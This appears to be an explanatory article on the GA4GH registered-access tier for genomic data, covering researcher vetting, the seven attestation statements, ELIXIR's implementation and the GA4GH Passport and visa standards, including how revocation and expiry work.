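# Registered access: the tier between open and controlled genomic data, and whether it suits model weights

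## What is registered access, and why was a tier between open and controlled data proposed?

Registered access lets people use sensitive research data without a committee reviewing their project. Users prove who they are, have an institution or a colleague confirm their professional role, and accept a standard set of terms. They may then use any dataset offered under registered access. Members of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition that promotes the sharing of genomic and health data, developed the idea between 2016 and 2018. They intended it as a tier between open access, where anyone can download data from the web, and controlled access, where a committee considers each proposed use.

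### What genomic datasets hold

The most detailed genomic datasets hold individual genomes, or lists of the variants (places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence) found in each participant. Others hold only summary frequencies, which give the share of a group that carries each variant. For example, Bravo is a browser for summary results from the US sequencing programme TOPMed, and one release covered 463 million variants in 62,784 people, according to TOPMed's login page. Many datasets also link genetic findings to health records or to a phenotype (a person's observable traits, including symptoms).

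Genomic data is often more useful when it is linked to other details about a person. Clinicians who find an unexplained variant in a patient with a rare disease can use DECIPHER, a web platform founded in 2004, to look for other patients with a similar variant and symptoms. Its records can include age, sex, photographs and the condition of the parents (Chatzimichali, Brent and colleagues, *Facilitating Collaboration in Rare Genetic Disorders Through Effective Matchmaking in DECIPHER*, 2015). These details help clinicians recognise a match, but they could also allow a neighbour to identify the patient.

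GA4GH's *Data Sharing Lexicon* (2016) warns that someone may still indirectly identify a person whose name has been replaced with a code, and adds that data that never carried any identifier are of very little use in genomic research. Even summary frequencies for a group carry some risk, as a 2008 attack showed. The potential harm also varies by dataset, so frequencies for a small or vulnerable population may deserve more protection than the same figures for a large one.

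Consent is a separate obstacle to open access, because participants agree to some uses of their data and not to others, and nobody can hold an anonymous downloader to those limits. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (Cabili, Carey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a dataset available only for non-commercial research on cancer.

### Open access, controlled access and the committee

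Under open access, anyone may use the data without identifying themselves, though a licence may apply. DECIPHER shares part of its collection this way, and by 2022 it openly displayed about 40,000 patient records, each with the patient's explicit consent (Foreman, Brent and colleagues, *DECIPHER*, 2022).

Under controlled access, a data holder releases data project by project, after reviewing who is asking and what they plan to do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs one of the main controlled-access archives, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). A researcher who wants individual records from a diabetes study held there submits a data access request describing the research to a data access committee (DAC). According to *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021), the committee verifies the applicant's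 identity and determines whether the proposed research falls within the uses permitted for that dataset. Reviewers have typically also looked for academic publications as a sign that the applicant can handle the data. If the committee approves the request, the researcher and their institution agree to terms of use, and the researcher either downloads the data or analyses them in a shared computing environment.

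The procedure is much the same in Europe. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* describes an electronic version run by ELIXIR, the European infrastructure for life-science information. A principal investigator applies on behalf of everyone on the project and commits to the licence terms. The system then sends the application to the committee that the dataset's owner named, and the owner can later revoke the permission.

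### Permission that follows the role

Like controlled access, registered access checks who the user is and requires them to agree to terms, but it does not review their project. Permission depends on the user's role, such as researcher or clinician, rather than on their stated plans for a particular dataset.

In computer security, this arrangement is called role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people to it, so a hospital can let every ward nurse open the ward's charts without deciding separately for each nurse and chart. Governments and companies use the method widely. It appealed for genomics because one registration could, in principle, give access to every dataset shared on those terms.

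Stephanie Dyke, an ethics and policy researcher at McGill University, and five colleagues set out the model in 2016 in a paper called *Registered access: a 'Triple-A' approach*. The three As are authentication, attestation and authorisation, which roughly mean proving identity, agreeing to conditions and receiving permission. In that early work, they studied the model's ethical and legal feasibility and proposed keeping several elements of controlled-access review, including some judgement of the user's competence.

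*Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) made the fuller proposal two years later. Its 47 authors included staff of the NIH, the European Bioinformatics Institute, Google and Microsoft, and they tested the idea against three GA4GH projects that had each run into the limits of the existing choices.

- The Beacon Project lets a user ask many databases whether they contain a given variant. Its planners wanted to tell registered users more than yes or no, for example that the variant occurs in people with a particular disease.
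- The Matchmaker Exchange connects rare-disease databases, DECIPHER's open records among them. It could only link two investigators who had each entered a similar patient. With registration, an investigator could see details of a matching case, including variants in a specific gene, without a matching patient of their own.
- The BRCA Challenge pools evidence on variants in two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Its main resource is public, but some of the patient data behind the interpretations lacked consent for open release.

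All three wanted to share information they could not safely publish with more people than a committee could comfortably review. Voisin and colleagues later described the tier's typical uses in similar terms, as finding relevant datasets and seeing detailed summary data that a holder cannot give to anonymous visitors. Individual genomes for open-ended analysis were not the obvious first candidate for the tier.

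The 2018 paper was a proposal by GA4GH members but not a formal GA4GH standard, which requires a separate peer, security and ethics review.

### The authors' reasons

The first reason for proposing a middle tier was the load on data access committees. Cabili and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few months before the main proposal and shared some of its authors, describe thousands of datasets, each requiring a separate application to a separate committee. Each committee checks the applicant's identity, credentials and affiliation by its own standard and cannot rely on another committee's checks, so the applicant waits each time. Mikael Linden, a co-leader of ELIXIR's service for authenticating and authorising researchers, argued in GA4GH's announcement of the 2018 paper that a researcher whose status is already on record would have no waiting time.

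This is a good argument for checking identity once, but a weaker one for dropping project review. Cabili and colleagues propose a shared credential, the Library Card, that would spare committees repeated identity checks under controlled access too. They also describe software that compares a proposed use with a dataset's consent limits. A system could adopt both and still require every applicant to submit a project for review.

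Project review works badly for researchers who want to use many datasets at once. Someone who wants to know which of several hundred collections contain a rare variant cannot sensibly write a research plan for each one first, and often cannot write even one plan until they have seen what the collections hold. Faster review would not solve this, because the committees are set up to judge a defined study.

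Another reason for the new tier was clinicians' need for access. Dyke and colleagues note that many clinical care professionals had generally lacked access through the controlled system. A doctor trying to interpret one variant in one patient has a clinical question but no research project to submit. A tier that recognises "clinician" as a role in its own right gives that doctor access.

There was also an ethical argument for registered access. Dyke and colleagues hold that data holders should use the less restrictive control wherever it is suitable, because needless barriers frustrate the wishes of participants who gave their data so that people would use them. They claim only that registered access suits specific datasets whose existing consent and ethical approval allow it, and they rely on trust that registered users will take as much care as users approved by a committee. They give no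 measurements of waiting times or committee hours, so the evidence for the size of the problem is largely the word of people who ran or used controlled-access systems. Their accounts have some value, but these people had an interest in a simpler process.

The proponents also did not entirely agree on how widely registered access would apply. Cabili and colleagues expected a large volume of data to stay under controlled access. Dyke and colleagues thought registered access might eventually replace many controlled-access mechanisms, and that data access committees would then move on to other work, such as deciding which data suit the new tier.

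Researchers have since objected to having only two options for research data in general. Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023), in *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, argue that dividing data into public and restricted is no longer enough, and they describe seven tiers.

### The forerunners

Registration was already in use when GA4GH took it up. The Wellcome Trust Case-Control Consortium, a large study of the genetics of common diseases, began to require it for access to summary frequencies after researchers showed that such data might expose participants. Its data access committee judged the risk low and considered registration consistent with what participants had agreed to. Dyke and colleagues list several other projects that required registration, though what they asked of users varied widely.

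Bravo required the least of its users, who only had to log in with a Google account linked to a work email address and accept conditions of use online. According to TOPMed's login page, these steps are meant to protect participants' privacy, and anyone whose work email has no Google account should create one.

DECIPHER relies on personal knowledge to decide who can see its data. Each contributing centre names a senior clinician as coordinator, who approves or rejects requests for access from people at that centre. Centres can also form consortia to share records with one another that they cannot yet publish. In 2015 DECIPHER held data on more than 51,500 patients, of whom only about a third had consented to public sharing, and by 2022 six consortia were sharing more than 63,000 records among their members. However, approval covers only the data of a particular project or consortium, and does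 not give a person general recognition as a researcher.

PhenomeCentral, another database for matching patients with very rare disorders, came closer to the later GA4GH model. It admitted only clinicians and bona fide researchers, meaning people whom others can confirm do research. Its staff checked institutional email addresses, publications, conference activity and mentions on institutional websites, and a senior colleague could vouch for a trainee who had no record yet. Registration did not give users access to every patient record. *Improving diagnosis for rare diseases*, an account of an Italian network for undiagnosed patients, explains that a record's owner can keep it private, let others discover only that a match exists, or show it to all registered users, a setting PhenomeCentral calls "public". The paper also gives a small indication of what such sharing can achieve, reporting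 potential matches for 7 of the network's 12 patients.

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a recurring contest in which teams predict traits or disease from genetic data, had the most mixed group of users. In one round, teams received the protein-coding DNA of 111 people and had to say which 64 had Crohn's disease. Anyone could open an account for the 2015 round, but they had to initial a data use agreement and wait for the organisers' approval, according to CAGI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants ranged from established scientists to company staff, trainees and people with no affiliation, so CAGI sorted its datasets by sensitivity and gave students more access if a mentor vouched for them. Deciding who counted as a bona fide researcher was hard enough that CAGI sought outside help. According to *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes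 progress and prospects*, an Ethics Forum launched in 2015 advised on that question and on the tiers. Its contributors included bioethicists, clinicians and patient advocates.

The big archives had their own version. The European Genome-phenome Archive showed extra information about its controlled datasets to any user who had already been granted access to one of them, so one past approval served as a credential.

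These projects made it plausible that registration could work, at least for modest amounts of data and fairly close communities. GA4GH would still have to fix two problems: a coordinator's approval at DECIPHER meant something quite different from a Google login at Bravo, and neither gave another database much information about the user. Dyke and colleagues considered several grades of registration to suit different projects, then settled on one minimum standard that systems in different countries could recognise.

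### More than a login

Registered access is often simplified to an identity check, where anyone who signs in gets access to the data. Bravo's example helps explain this simplification, and GA4GH's early wording encouraged it. The 2016 GA4GH lexicon defines registered access as "a system of authentication and self-declaration prior to providing access to data", without mentioning the user's role.

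The model that GA4GH members published in 2018 goes further by requiring confirmation, from someone other than the user or through a professional licence, that the user is a researcher or a clinician. The user must also accept stated duties, such as not trying to identify participants. A data holder can use a verified name to pursue someone after a misuse, but a confirmed role also gives the holder some reason to expect care beforehand, because an employer or a licensing body has already judged the person and can discipline them. Dyke and colleagues say openly that they have delegated the access decision to established employment, accreditation or accomplishment. The tier's protection therefore depends heavily on how well those outside bodies know the people they confirm.

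## How does someone become a registered user under the GA4GH model?

Registration has three stages, which Dyke and colleagues call authentication, attestation and authorization. Attestation covers agreement to terms and also establishes that the person meets the conditions attached to the data.

ELIXIR ran the first pilot through the login service it had launched for life scientists in 2016, so many of the practical details below come from that pilot.

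### Authentication

Applicants give their name, title, position and affiliation, along with an institutional email address, phone number, website and postal address. Anyone can check most of these details with a web search or a call to the institution's switchboard.

Someone else must then confirm the applicant's role, unless the applicant is a licensed clinician. A researcher's home institution can confirm that they do research, or a colleague can vouch for them if the colleague's own institution has confirmed that colleague. A researcher who registered through a colleague therefore cannot vouch for anyone else, which prevents long chains of users whom no institution has confirmed.

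A clinician can also ask their employer to confirm their role, or give their professional licence number, such as a General Medical Council number in the UK. A licence gives a data holder more to rely on than a colleague's word because licensed clinicians are subject to professional discipline.

An institution can confirm a researcher's status automatically. Since 2005, universities and research institutes have run identity federations, which let staff use their work login on outside websites, and by 2018 they existed in 72 countries. When a researcher logs in to ELIXIR this way, the university's system also reports their status. ELIXIR looks for the status "faculty", which *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* defines as a researcher or teacher. The broader status "member" also covers students and other staff. An email address is weaker evidence, because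 administrators and undergraduates often have the same kind of address as researchers.

Some universities' systems cannot send this information, so ELIXIR also lets a university representative confirm researchers by hand. *Manual assignment of affiliation* (Linden and Bucik, 2019) describes the process. Someone at the university asks ELIXIR for the role, and ELIXIR's staff check with their technical coordinator for that country before granting it. The representative then receives an email whenever a researcher asks for confirmation, and approves the request online.

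Dyke and colleagues also considered accepting publications, or researcher identifiers such as ORCID, a permanent number that researchers attach to their work. Critics doubted that either shows what a person does now, since both remain valid after someone leaves research. They also worried about predatory journals, which publish work of dubious quality. ELIXIR's early service nonetheless accepted anyone who could match their account to a single paper in a European publications archive. *A report on how the GA4GH researcher ID specifications have been implemented* (Linden, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) lists only three ways to prove researcher status: a university login, confirmation from a university representative, or a colleague who vouches for the person.

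Applicants who fit none of the routes can ask a data access committee to assess them individually. The committee would decide whether the person should be registered, rather than whether one project may use one dataset. Committees could also register people whose organisations have no way to confirm them yet. This fallback means the system does not depend entirely on university logins and licence numbers, but it brings back some of the manual work that registration was supposed to remove.

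### Attestation

The applicant next agrees to seven statements, which ELIXIR's *Bona fide researcher service* sets out in full. In paraphrase, the user promises the following:

1. They work in biological or health research and will use the data only for that. Clinicians instead declare that they work in genetic or genomic medicine and will use the data only for that.
2. Their use will be consistent with GA4GH's Framework for Responsible Sharing of Genomic and Health-Related Data, the alliance's founding statement of principles.
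3. They will follow the ethical and legal rules that apply at their institution and in their country or region.
4. They will not try to identify anyone in the dataset, unless the institution behind the data provider has given written permission beforehand.
5. They will keep the data confidential and share them only with people who have specific authorisation.
6. They will protect the data from unauthorised access, and delete every copy when they no longer need the data or their permission runs out.
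7. They will keep to the purposes the provider allows and to any Consent Codes, which are standard labels for the limits that participants' consent places on use.

The exception in the fourth statement serves two purposes. A research team that discovers something important to a participant's health may need to contact that person. Researchers who study privacy may need to attempt re-identification to find out how easily someone else could do it.

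Nobody checks these promises when the user makes them. In ELIXIR's system, a user who already has researcher status gets access to the registered tier automatically on submitting the form. The first statement relies on honesty more than it may appear to, because a university that reports someone as "faculty" doesn't report their field. A historian would pass the same check as a geneticist, and would be kept out only by answering the declaration honestly. Dyke and colleagues suggest that universities could eventually report whether someone works in biology or health, which would solve most of this problem.

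The statements are still useful because they tell users the rules, and a user who has accepted them cannot easily claim ignorance later. Dyke and colleagues also planned a short educational module and security guidance, including advice to encrypt stored data and data in transit.

A data holder may add further statements for a particular dataset. Australian Genomics, a national research network, was considering asking researchers for proof that an ethics committee had approved their work. But each addition makes it harder to combine data from many sources, because the user must satisfy several sets of conditions. Dyke and colleagues would therefore allow changes to the shared definitions only where participants' consent or national law requires them.

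### Authorization and trust in institutions

Once a user has a confirmed role and has accepted the statements, the data holder's system can admit them automatically. According to GA4GH's *a new access tier for genomic and health related data*, the system should ideally recheck users' credentials each time they request a dataset.

The registry that keeps the user's registration and the organisation that holds the data may be in different countries. The data holder must therefore trust the registry, and the registry must trust the university or hospital that confirmed the user.

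Dyke and colleagues report that deciding which institutions to trust was often "more controversial and difficult" than verifying individuals. An employer can usually confirm whether someone works there as a researcher, but there is no agreed list of employers reliable enough to ask. Universities are easier to judge because funders vet them and they can be expected to know their own researchers. Clinicians who handle genetic data, however, may work in public hospitals, charities, private genetics centres or primary care practices that treat inherited conditions. A strict standard would exclude some small clinics that need the data, while a loose one might let a private company with little oversight confirm anyone it liked.

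Wrongly trusting an institution also has wider effects than wrongly accepting one person, because the institution can then confirm any number of unsuitable users. Membership of an identity federation is not enough to show that an institution can be trusted, since the UK federation applies only minimal checks to organisations that join. The federations also lacked a widely used common standard for how carefully members verify their people's identities. The 2018 proposal describes this problem well but does not provide such a standard.

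Cabili and colleagues proposed a partial solution, the Library Card. When an institution joined, its signing official (the person authorised to commit the institution) would certify that its identity management met a set of requirements. A researcher would then apply for a card, complete online training and use the card much as people use a Facebook account to sign in to other websites. The card would show how strong the evidence was for each claim about its holder. For example, a claimed affiliation might rest on the researcher's own word, an institutional email address or confirmation from an authorised person at the institution. A data holder with sensitive records could require that confirmation.

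Cabili and colleagues wanted the library card to become the credential for registered access, but the name was later used for something narrower. Lawson (2020), in *Next Generation Data Access Models*, describes a Library Card Agreement for controlled access. Signing officials had been reviewing every request a researcher made and signing a different agreement for each data access committee. The new agreement let them approve a researcher in advance to send any number of requests directly to a committee. *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, a page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reports that a pilot with NIH committees finalised this agreement. A researcher with one of these cards still has to submit each project for review. GA4GH instead chose its Passport standard to carry registered status between systems.

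### When someone changes job

Registration depends on accurate information about users, which can go out of date when they change jobs. A doctor who moves into research may need to change category, and someone who leaves the profession should lose their status. Dyke and colleagues call for clear procedures for reviewing and revoking status, and say that registries will have to show that sponsoring institutions act in time.

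ELIXIR relies mainly on an expiry date to deal with researchers who leave their university. A university's confirmation lasts 12 months, after which the researcher must log in through the university again or ask its representative to renew the approval. A researcher who logs in this way in January and leaves the university in February could keep their status for most of a year, unless someone intervenes. ELIXIR also requires users to keep their registered information up to date, but this depends on departing researchers reporting a change that may end their access.

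A shorter period would be a fairly easy improvement for people with a suitable university login, who would only have to log in again. It would mean more work for universities that confirm researchers by hand, which probably have the least developed systems.

### A doctoral student with no publications

Suppose a doctoral student studying an inherited heart condition wants to use the ELIXIR Beacon Network to find out how common a variant is. She needs registered status to see frequencies there.

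She logs in with her university account. The university lists her as a student, so ELIXIR does not receive the "faculty" status it needs. Publishing a paper would not help her under the routes that Linden and colleagues describe. But universities have some freedom in whom they call faculty, so a student whom the university also employs as a researcher might qualify immediately.

Otherwise, she fills in an online application and names her supervisor, whom the university does list as faculty. Once the supervisor approves the application, ELIXIR records the student as a bona fide researcher. She accepts the seven statements and can then run her query, without anyone having asked what her project is. Linden and colleagues reported in 2021 that ELIXIR had implemented this route, but ELIXIR's page for users marks the application form as "coming soon", so it is unclear how easily a student could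 use it.

The student would have a harder time at some controlled-access repositories. FaceBase, which holds data on the development of the face and skull, does not let graduate students or postdoctoral researchers submit requests. A permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher must apply, directly oversee any trainees named in the request and take responsibility for the team's compliance with the terms. She needs a senior colleague in both systems, but under the GA4GH model her supervisor only confirms who she is and what she does, while at FaceBase the senior colleague takes continuing responsibility for her work.

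The difference matters when she finishes her doctorate. Her university will update its records, but she got her registered status because her supervisor vouched for her. Dyke and colleagues do not require people who vouch for researchers to tell the registry when someone leaves research, although their general call for timely review seems to imply a similar duty.

### When a voucher is wrong

If the student tried to identify a participant, she would break the fourth statement and be the obvious person to hold responsible. Dyke and colleagues warn that people who register through a colleague may have no institution to back them if a claim arises. They add that people who vouch for others "could also potentially be held liable", but do not say for what or under which country's law.

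A voucher confirms that they know the applicant, have identified them and can corroborate that they are a researcher. If that is false, perhaps because a supervisor approved a stranger as a favour, there is at least a basis for a complaint. But if the supervisor accurately described a real student who later misused the data, it is difficult to see what the supervisor would be liable for, unless the university's own rules make supervisors responsible. This second case seems more likely, and the main penalty for the voucher would probably be embarrassment. The design makes some use of that, since registered users would be able to see who had vouched for whom.

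Dyke and colleagues point to Debian as evidence that vouching can work on a large scale. Debian is a community that maintains a free operating system, and its members can change software that many other people run. Each member has a cryptographic key, a digital credential that proves an upload came from them. At the time of the 2018 paper, newcomers needed at least one existing member to sign their key to join. Debian's current guidance asks for two signatures from most applicants.

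Debian tells members to sign a key only after meeting its owner in person and verifying their identity, commonly with a passport or other government identification. In a Debian (2015) mailing-list discussion of this rule, one participant argued that knowing who someone is also lets the community impose consequences if that person acts maliciously.

The comparison supports vouching in general more than it supports the GA4GH version. Dyke and colleagues require a voucher to have identified the applicant, but do not require a meeting in person or an inspection of a document. ELIXIR's vouchers approve a request if they feel confident about it. Debian also separates two checks that GA4GH combines. A key signature confirms the applicant's identity, and another member must speak in favour of admitting them.

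Debian can also expel a member who breaks the rules, which stops them from uploading more software. Removing a registered user prevents further queries but does not recover data the user has already copied. This matters less for a service like Beacon, which returns limited answers, than it would for downloadable patient records.

### What an institution can enforce

The parties to NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement for controlled access are the investigator, their institution and NIH. If the investigator breaks the terms, NIH can turn to the institution, which has also promised to meet them.

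The GA4GH model has no such agreement. Dyke and colleagues expect that after a misuse, a data holder would ask the user's institution to take disciplinary action, as happens in some cases of plagiarism or falsified data. The institution's own employment and misconduct rules allow it to investigate the researcher, impose a penalty and stop confirming them as faculty. Dyke and colleagues also suggest that institutions may require staff who use health data to sign a code of conduct, which would give the institution a firmer basis for action.

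However, the data holder can only ask the institution to investigate and report back. The institution has not promised the data holder that it will do either, so a university that wanted to avoid publicity could do very little and still not break any agreement. It might not even know that the researcher had registered, because the automatic route requires no action from anyone at the university other than the researcher. The institution's confirmation of the researcher may therefore be only a job category reported by its computer system.

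To protect researchers' privacy, Dyke and colleagues propose that registries send data holders a code instead of a name, together with the user's status and how they obtained it. After a misuse, the data holder would have to ask the registry to identify the user. This should work if the registry keeps good records and responds quickly, but enforcement would also depend on another organisation.

Requiring every institution to sign an agreement, as the US All of Us Research Program does, would solve part of the problem. It would also bring back some of the negotiation that GA4GH hoped to avoid and exclude researchers whose institutions do not sign. The informal arrangement seems a reasonable compromise for summary data with a low risk of harm. It is harder to defend for individual records, because disciplining a researcher afterwards may not undo the harm to a participant.

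Dyke and colleagues also considered asking users for a short, plain-language description of their planned work, which the registry would publish. The descriptions would not have needed a committee's approval, but they would have let participants and the public see what people were doing with the data. Dyke and colleagues decided not to require them, though they said they might reconsider. Another suggestion was to publish links to registered researchers' public profiles, which would show who has access but not why. A description would be awkward to write for someone who wants to run a few exploratory queries, but even two sentences would give a data holder something to compare with what the user later did.

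## How does a GA4GH Passport carry registered status between institutions?

A data holder often has to rely on a registration that another organisation carried out, perhaps in another country. GA4GH developed two standards for sharing registered status, and its steering committee approved both in October 2019. The Passport standard sets a common format for statements about a user's roles and permissions, so that a computer can check them. The Authentication and Authorization Infrastructure (AAI) specification covers how users sign in and how the statements reach the data holder. It builds on OpenID Connect, a protocol that many websites use to let people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere.

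Each statement is a visa, and a user's Passport is their collection of visas. According to GA4GH's *Researcher Identities*, a visa can express either a registration or a committee's approval of a particular request, so the same system serves both registered and controlled access.

### The five types of visa

The current specification from GA4GH, version 1.2.1, defines five standard types:

- ResearcherStatus records that someone has recognised the user as a researcher of a stated kind. It can also cover clinicians.
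- AcceptedTermsAndPolicies records that the user has accepted a stated set of terms.
- ControlledAccessGrants records permission to use a particular dataset, usually because a data access committee approved a request.
- AffiliationAndRole records the user's position at an institution, such as faculty at the University of Cambridge.
- LinkedIdentities records that two or more accounts belong to the same person.

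For registered access, a user needs a ResearcherStatus visa and an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa. Both must contain the permanent web address of the 2018 paper by Dyke and colleagues. This address identifies the version of the registration conditions, so if a later document changed them, its address would be different and a visa for the old conditions would no longer match. The data holder's software compares the addresses character by character and must not open the page while deciding whether to grant access.

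One AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa therefore shows that a registered user has made all seven promises. A data holder that added its own terms would need another visa to show that the user had accepted them.

In a ControlledAccessGrants visa, the value identifies a dataset instead. The visa does not include the project that the committee approved because, according to GA4GH's FAQ, Passports do not currently carry the conditions or details of an approval. The computer that releases the data receives much the same kind of evidence in both tiers, but the tiers differ in what people checked beforehand.

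### What a visa contains

Besides its type and value, every visa must include its source (the organisation that made the statement) and when it did so. It must also include the issuer that signed the visa, the user's account, and the times of signing and expiry. The source and the issuer are often different. For example, a university may confirm that someone is a researcher, while ELIXIR signs the visa.

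An optional field called "by" shows what kind of authority was behind the statement. It has five possible values:

- "self", for users who speak for themselves, as they do when they accept terms
- "peer", for a colleague who vouches for the user
- "system", for information from the institution's computer records
- "so", for a signing official, who can commit the institution
- "dac", for a data access committee

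This field is a simple version of the evidence ratings that Cabili and colleagues planned for their Library Card, and a data holder could use it to refuse researchers vouched for only by a colleague. However, GA4GH requires the field for accepted terms and controlled-access grants but not for researcher status. If an issuer leaves it out, the data holder must treat the authority behind the status as unknown.

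The specification defines a "peer" as a colleague who holds the same type of visa with the same value. It does not repeat the 2018 rule that the colleague's own institution must have confirmed them, so a registry has to apply that rule itself before it records a new user's status.

Visas generally leave out the names of the people who made the statements, and GA4GH advises issuers to omit identity details that are not needed for the access decision. The Passport therefore cannot show registered users who vouched for whom, which the 2018 proposal intended them to see, so the registry would have to publish that separately.

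### From the university to the data holder

A visa begins as a statement from an "assertion source", which GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile* defines as the organisation with the authority to make the statement and the responsibility to maintain it. For researcher status, this is usually the user's university or hospital. The statement is stored in a database called a repository. A visa issuer then reads the statement, puts it into the standard format and signs it.

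The signature is a string of characters that the issuer computes from the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed that exact text. If someone later changes a date or a status, the check fails.

Next, a broker signs the user in, often by sending them to their university's login page. The broker collects the user's visas from one or more issuers and makes them available to the data holder. The data holder's software, which GA4GH calls a clearinghouse, then checks the visas against the holder's policy. It refuses access if a required visa is missing or it cannot confirm that the visas are authentic.

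Each visa in a Passport keeps its own signature. GA4GH explains that without these signatures, a faulty or malicious broker could misreport what an issuer had written. Brokers pass on other issuers' visas "as is" and give no additional assurance about their quality.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. ELIXIR's login service, for example, is a broker and also manages the two visas for registered access. Controlled access usually involves more parties. Voisin and colleagues describe how a committee records its approval in the European Genome-phenome Archive's database, the archive signs a visa, and ELIXIR's broker collects the visa when the researcher signs in.

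A university and an archive may know the same researcher by different account names. A clearinghouse must not combine visas from separate accounts unless a source it trusts has confirmed that the accounts belong to one person. Linden and colleagues point out that without a LinkedIdentities visa, no one could be sure that a malfunction or security flaw had not put several people's visas into one Passport.

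### What changed between versions 1.0 and 1.2

GA4GH's *Changes Between Versions 1.0 and 1.2* describes the version 1.0 Passport as an access token together with the list of visas it could obtain. No single signed file held the researcher's visas. After the researcher signed in, the broker sent the website they were using an access token, which worked as a temporary key. The website could pass this token to a data holder, whose clearinghouse then used it to request the visas from the broker.

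Version 1.2 of the AAI specification, dated January 2023, made the Passport a signed token that contains the visas. The website exchanges its access token at the broker for a Passport, and sends the data holder the Passport instead of the access token. This is safer because the Passport carries only the visas, while the access token can carry other permissions too. The website can also request a Passport meant only for particular data services.

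However, a clearinghouse that receives a ready-made Passport may miss changes made after the broker assembled it, because it can check the signatures and dates without contacting the broker. Under the older method, the clearinghouse fetched visas from the broker when it received a request, so it had a chance to pick up recent changes.

Version 1.2 also introduced a second signing method with shorter keys and renamed many technical terms. The exchange is optional, so brokers that follow version 1.0 still comply with version 1.2. The five visa types stayed the same.

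### A researcher queries a Beacon

Suppose a geneticist works at a university that reports her to ELIXIR as faculty. She wants to know how many people in a registered-access dataset carry a rare variant.

She can ask a Beacon, a service that answers questions about variants without handing over the underlying genomes. In the simplest query, she gives a chromosome, a position, the DNA letters normally found there and the letters she is looking for instead. *The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of answer in the current version, Beacon v2: a yes or no, the number of matching records, or additional information about those records, such as the patients' symptoms.

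The operator can set a different access tier for each kind of answer. For example, anyone might see a yes or no, registered users might see a count, and only people with a committee's approval might see the records. Operators limit access partly because a series of queries can reveal whether a known person is in the dataset.

On 5 January, the geneticist signs in to ELIXIR through her university and accepts the seven statements. On 2 February, she opens the Beacon's website and clicks the login button. Her browser takes her to the broker, which sends her to the university to sign in and then asks her permission to release her visas. The website receives a short code from the broker, exchanges it for an access token, and uses that token to obtain her Passport. In simplified form, the two visas that matter look like this:

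| Field | First visa | Second visa |
|---|---|---|
| Type | ResearcherStatus | AcceptedTermsAndPolicies |
| Value | Address of the 2018 paper | Address of the 2018 paper |
| Source | Her university | Her university |
| By | System | Self |
| Asserted | 5 January | 5 January |
| Issuer | ELIXIR | ELIXIR |
| Subject | Her ELIXIR account code | Her ELIXIR account code |
| Issued | 2 February | 2 February |
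| Expires | 16 February | 16 February |

The Beacon's clearinghouse checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that the data holder trusts the broker, the issuer and the university. It then compares the two values and finds that they match, so the Beacon returns the number of people who carry the variant. The Beacon has received an account code and her status, but no description of her project.

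### What happens when she leaves

On 6 February, she leaves the university. Her ResearcherStatus visa is no longer accurate, but its signature is still valid and it does not expire for another ten days.

The data holder may have no direct way to cancel a visa. GA4GH recommends that new systems issue visas as "Visa Document Tokens", and allows issuers to provide these without any revocation process. The glossary in NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* describes the equivalent tokens as ones that "cannot be revoked".

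The standard also includes visas that a data holder can check with the issuer. If one of these is more than an hour old, the clearinghouse must treat it as invalid unless the issuer confirms it. GA4GH has proposed removing this type of visa from future versions. Software that still holds the original access token can ask the broker for current information, but no more than once an hour for each clearinghouse. Without either check, revocation mostly means that the issuer stops providing new visas and the old ones remain usable until they expire.

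If the university told ELIXIR about her departure the same day, the delay would be at most ten days. But if nobody told ELIXIR, its system could keep issuing new two-week visas from the January record until the university's 12-month confirmation expired the following 5 January, 11 months after she left.

She would still need a way to sign in. If she used only her university account, and the university closed it promptly, the outdated record would do little harm. But research login services often accept other accounts. The Life Science login that the Portuguese Beacon uses, for instance, accepts Google, LinkedIn and ORCID. A researcher who had linked one of these to her registration might still get in.

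The sample Passport in the GA4GH specification also pairs a fresh visa with an old record. Its ResearcherStatus visa lasts 14 days, but the statement behind it was 351 days old when the issuer signed the visa. Lifetimes vary widely in other published examples. A visa from the European Genome-phenome Archive lasts one hour, NIH's sample Passport lasts 12 hours, and a test visa that Voisin and colleagues show lasts a year. All three are for controlled access, and these examples are not evidence of a general policy.

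A data holder can protect itself by limiting the age of the statement as well as the age of the visa. GA4GH's main test for granting access over a period of time is:

*current time + requested duration < the earlier of (visa expiry) and (time of the statement + maximum age)*

The data holder chooses how old a statement can be. If the Beacon accepted only statements less than 90 days old, the geneticist's January confirmation would stop working on 5 April, about two months after she left, no matter how many new visas ELIXIR had issued. When access depends on several visas, it ends as soon as one of them reaches its limit. A 90-day limit would also make every other researcher renew their status about four times a year.

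GA4GH also lets systems with short-lived tokens or an advanced method of revocation use a simpler test, which checks only whether the visa has expired. In this example, she would keep passing that test for as long as ELIXIR renewed her visas.

Even the stricter test depends on an accurate date. If the source's database does not record when someone made a statement, the issuer may use a recent date, provided the database is kept up to date. If it is poorly maintained, an old statement could carry a recent date.

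Another protection is to make one visa depend on another. In GA4GH's sample, permission to use a controlled dataset is valid only if the Passport also shows that the researcher is on Stanford's medical faculty. An issuer could attach a similar condition to researcher status, although the standard rule for registered access does not require it. The condition would help only if the university updated the affiliation more often than the researcher status, and in the sample both statements were made at the same time.

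GA4GH treats a visa's expiry as the point after which a data holder grants no new access and begins to remove existing access, so access may not end immediately. Linden and colleagues note that a long analysis may still be running when a visa expires. The operator must decide whether to check the visa only at the start, or to request a new one and stop the analysis if the issuer refuses. The choice hardly matters for a Beacon query, which takes a moment. Whichever the operator chooses, the geneticist keeps any answers she has already received.

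### Who uses Passports, and for which tier?

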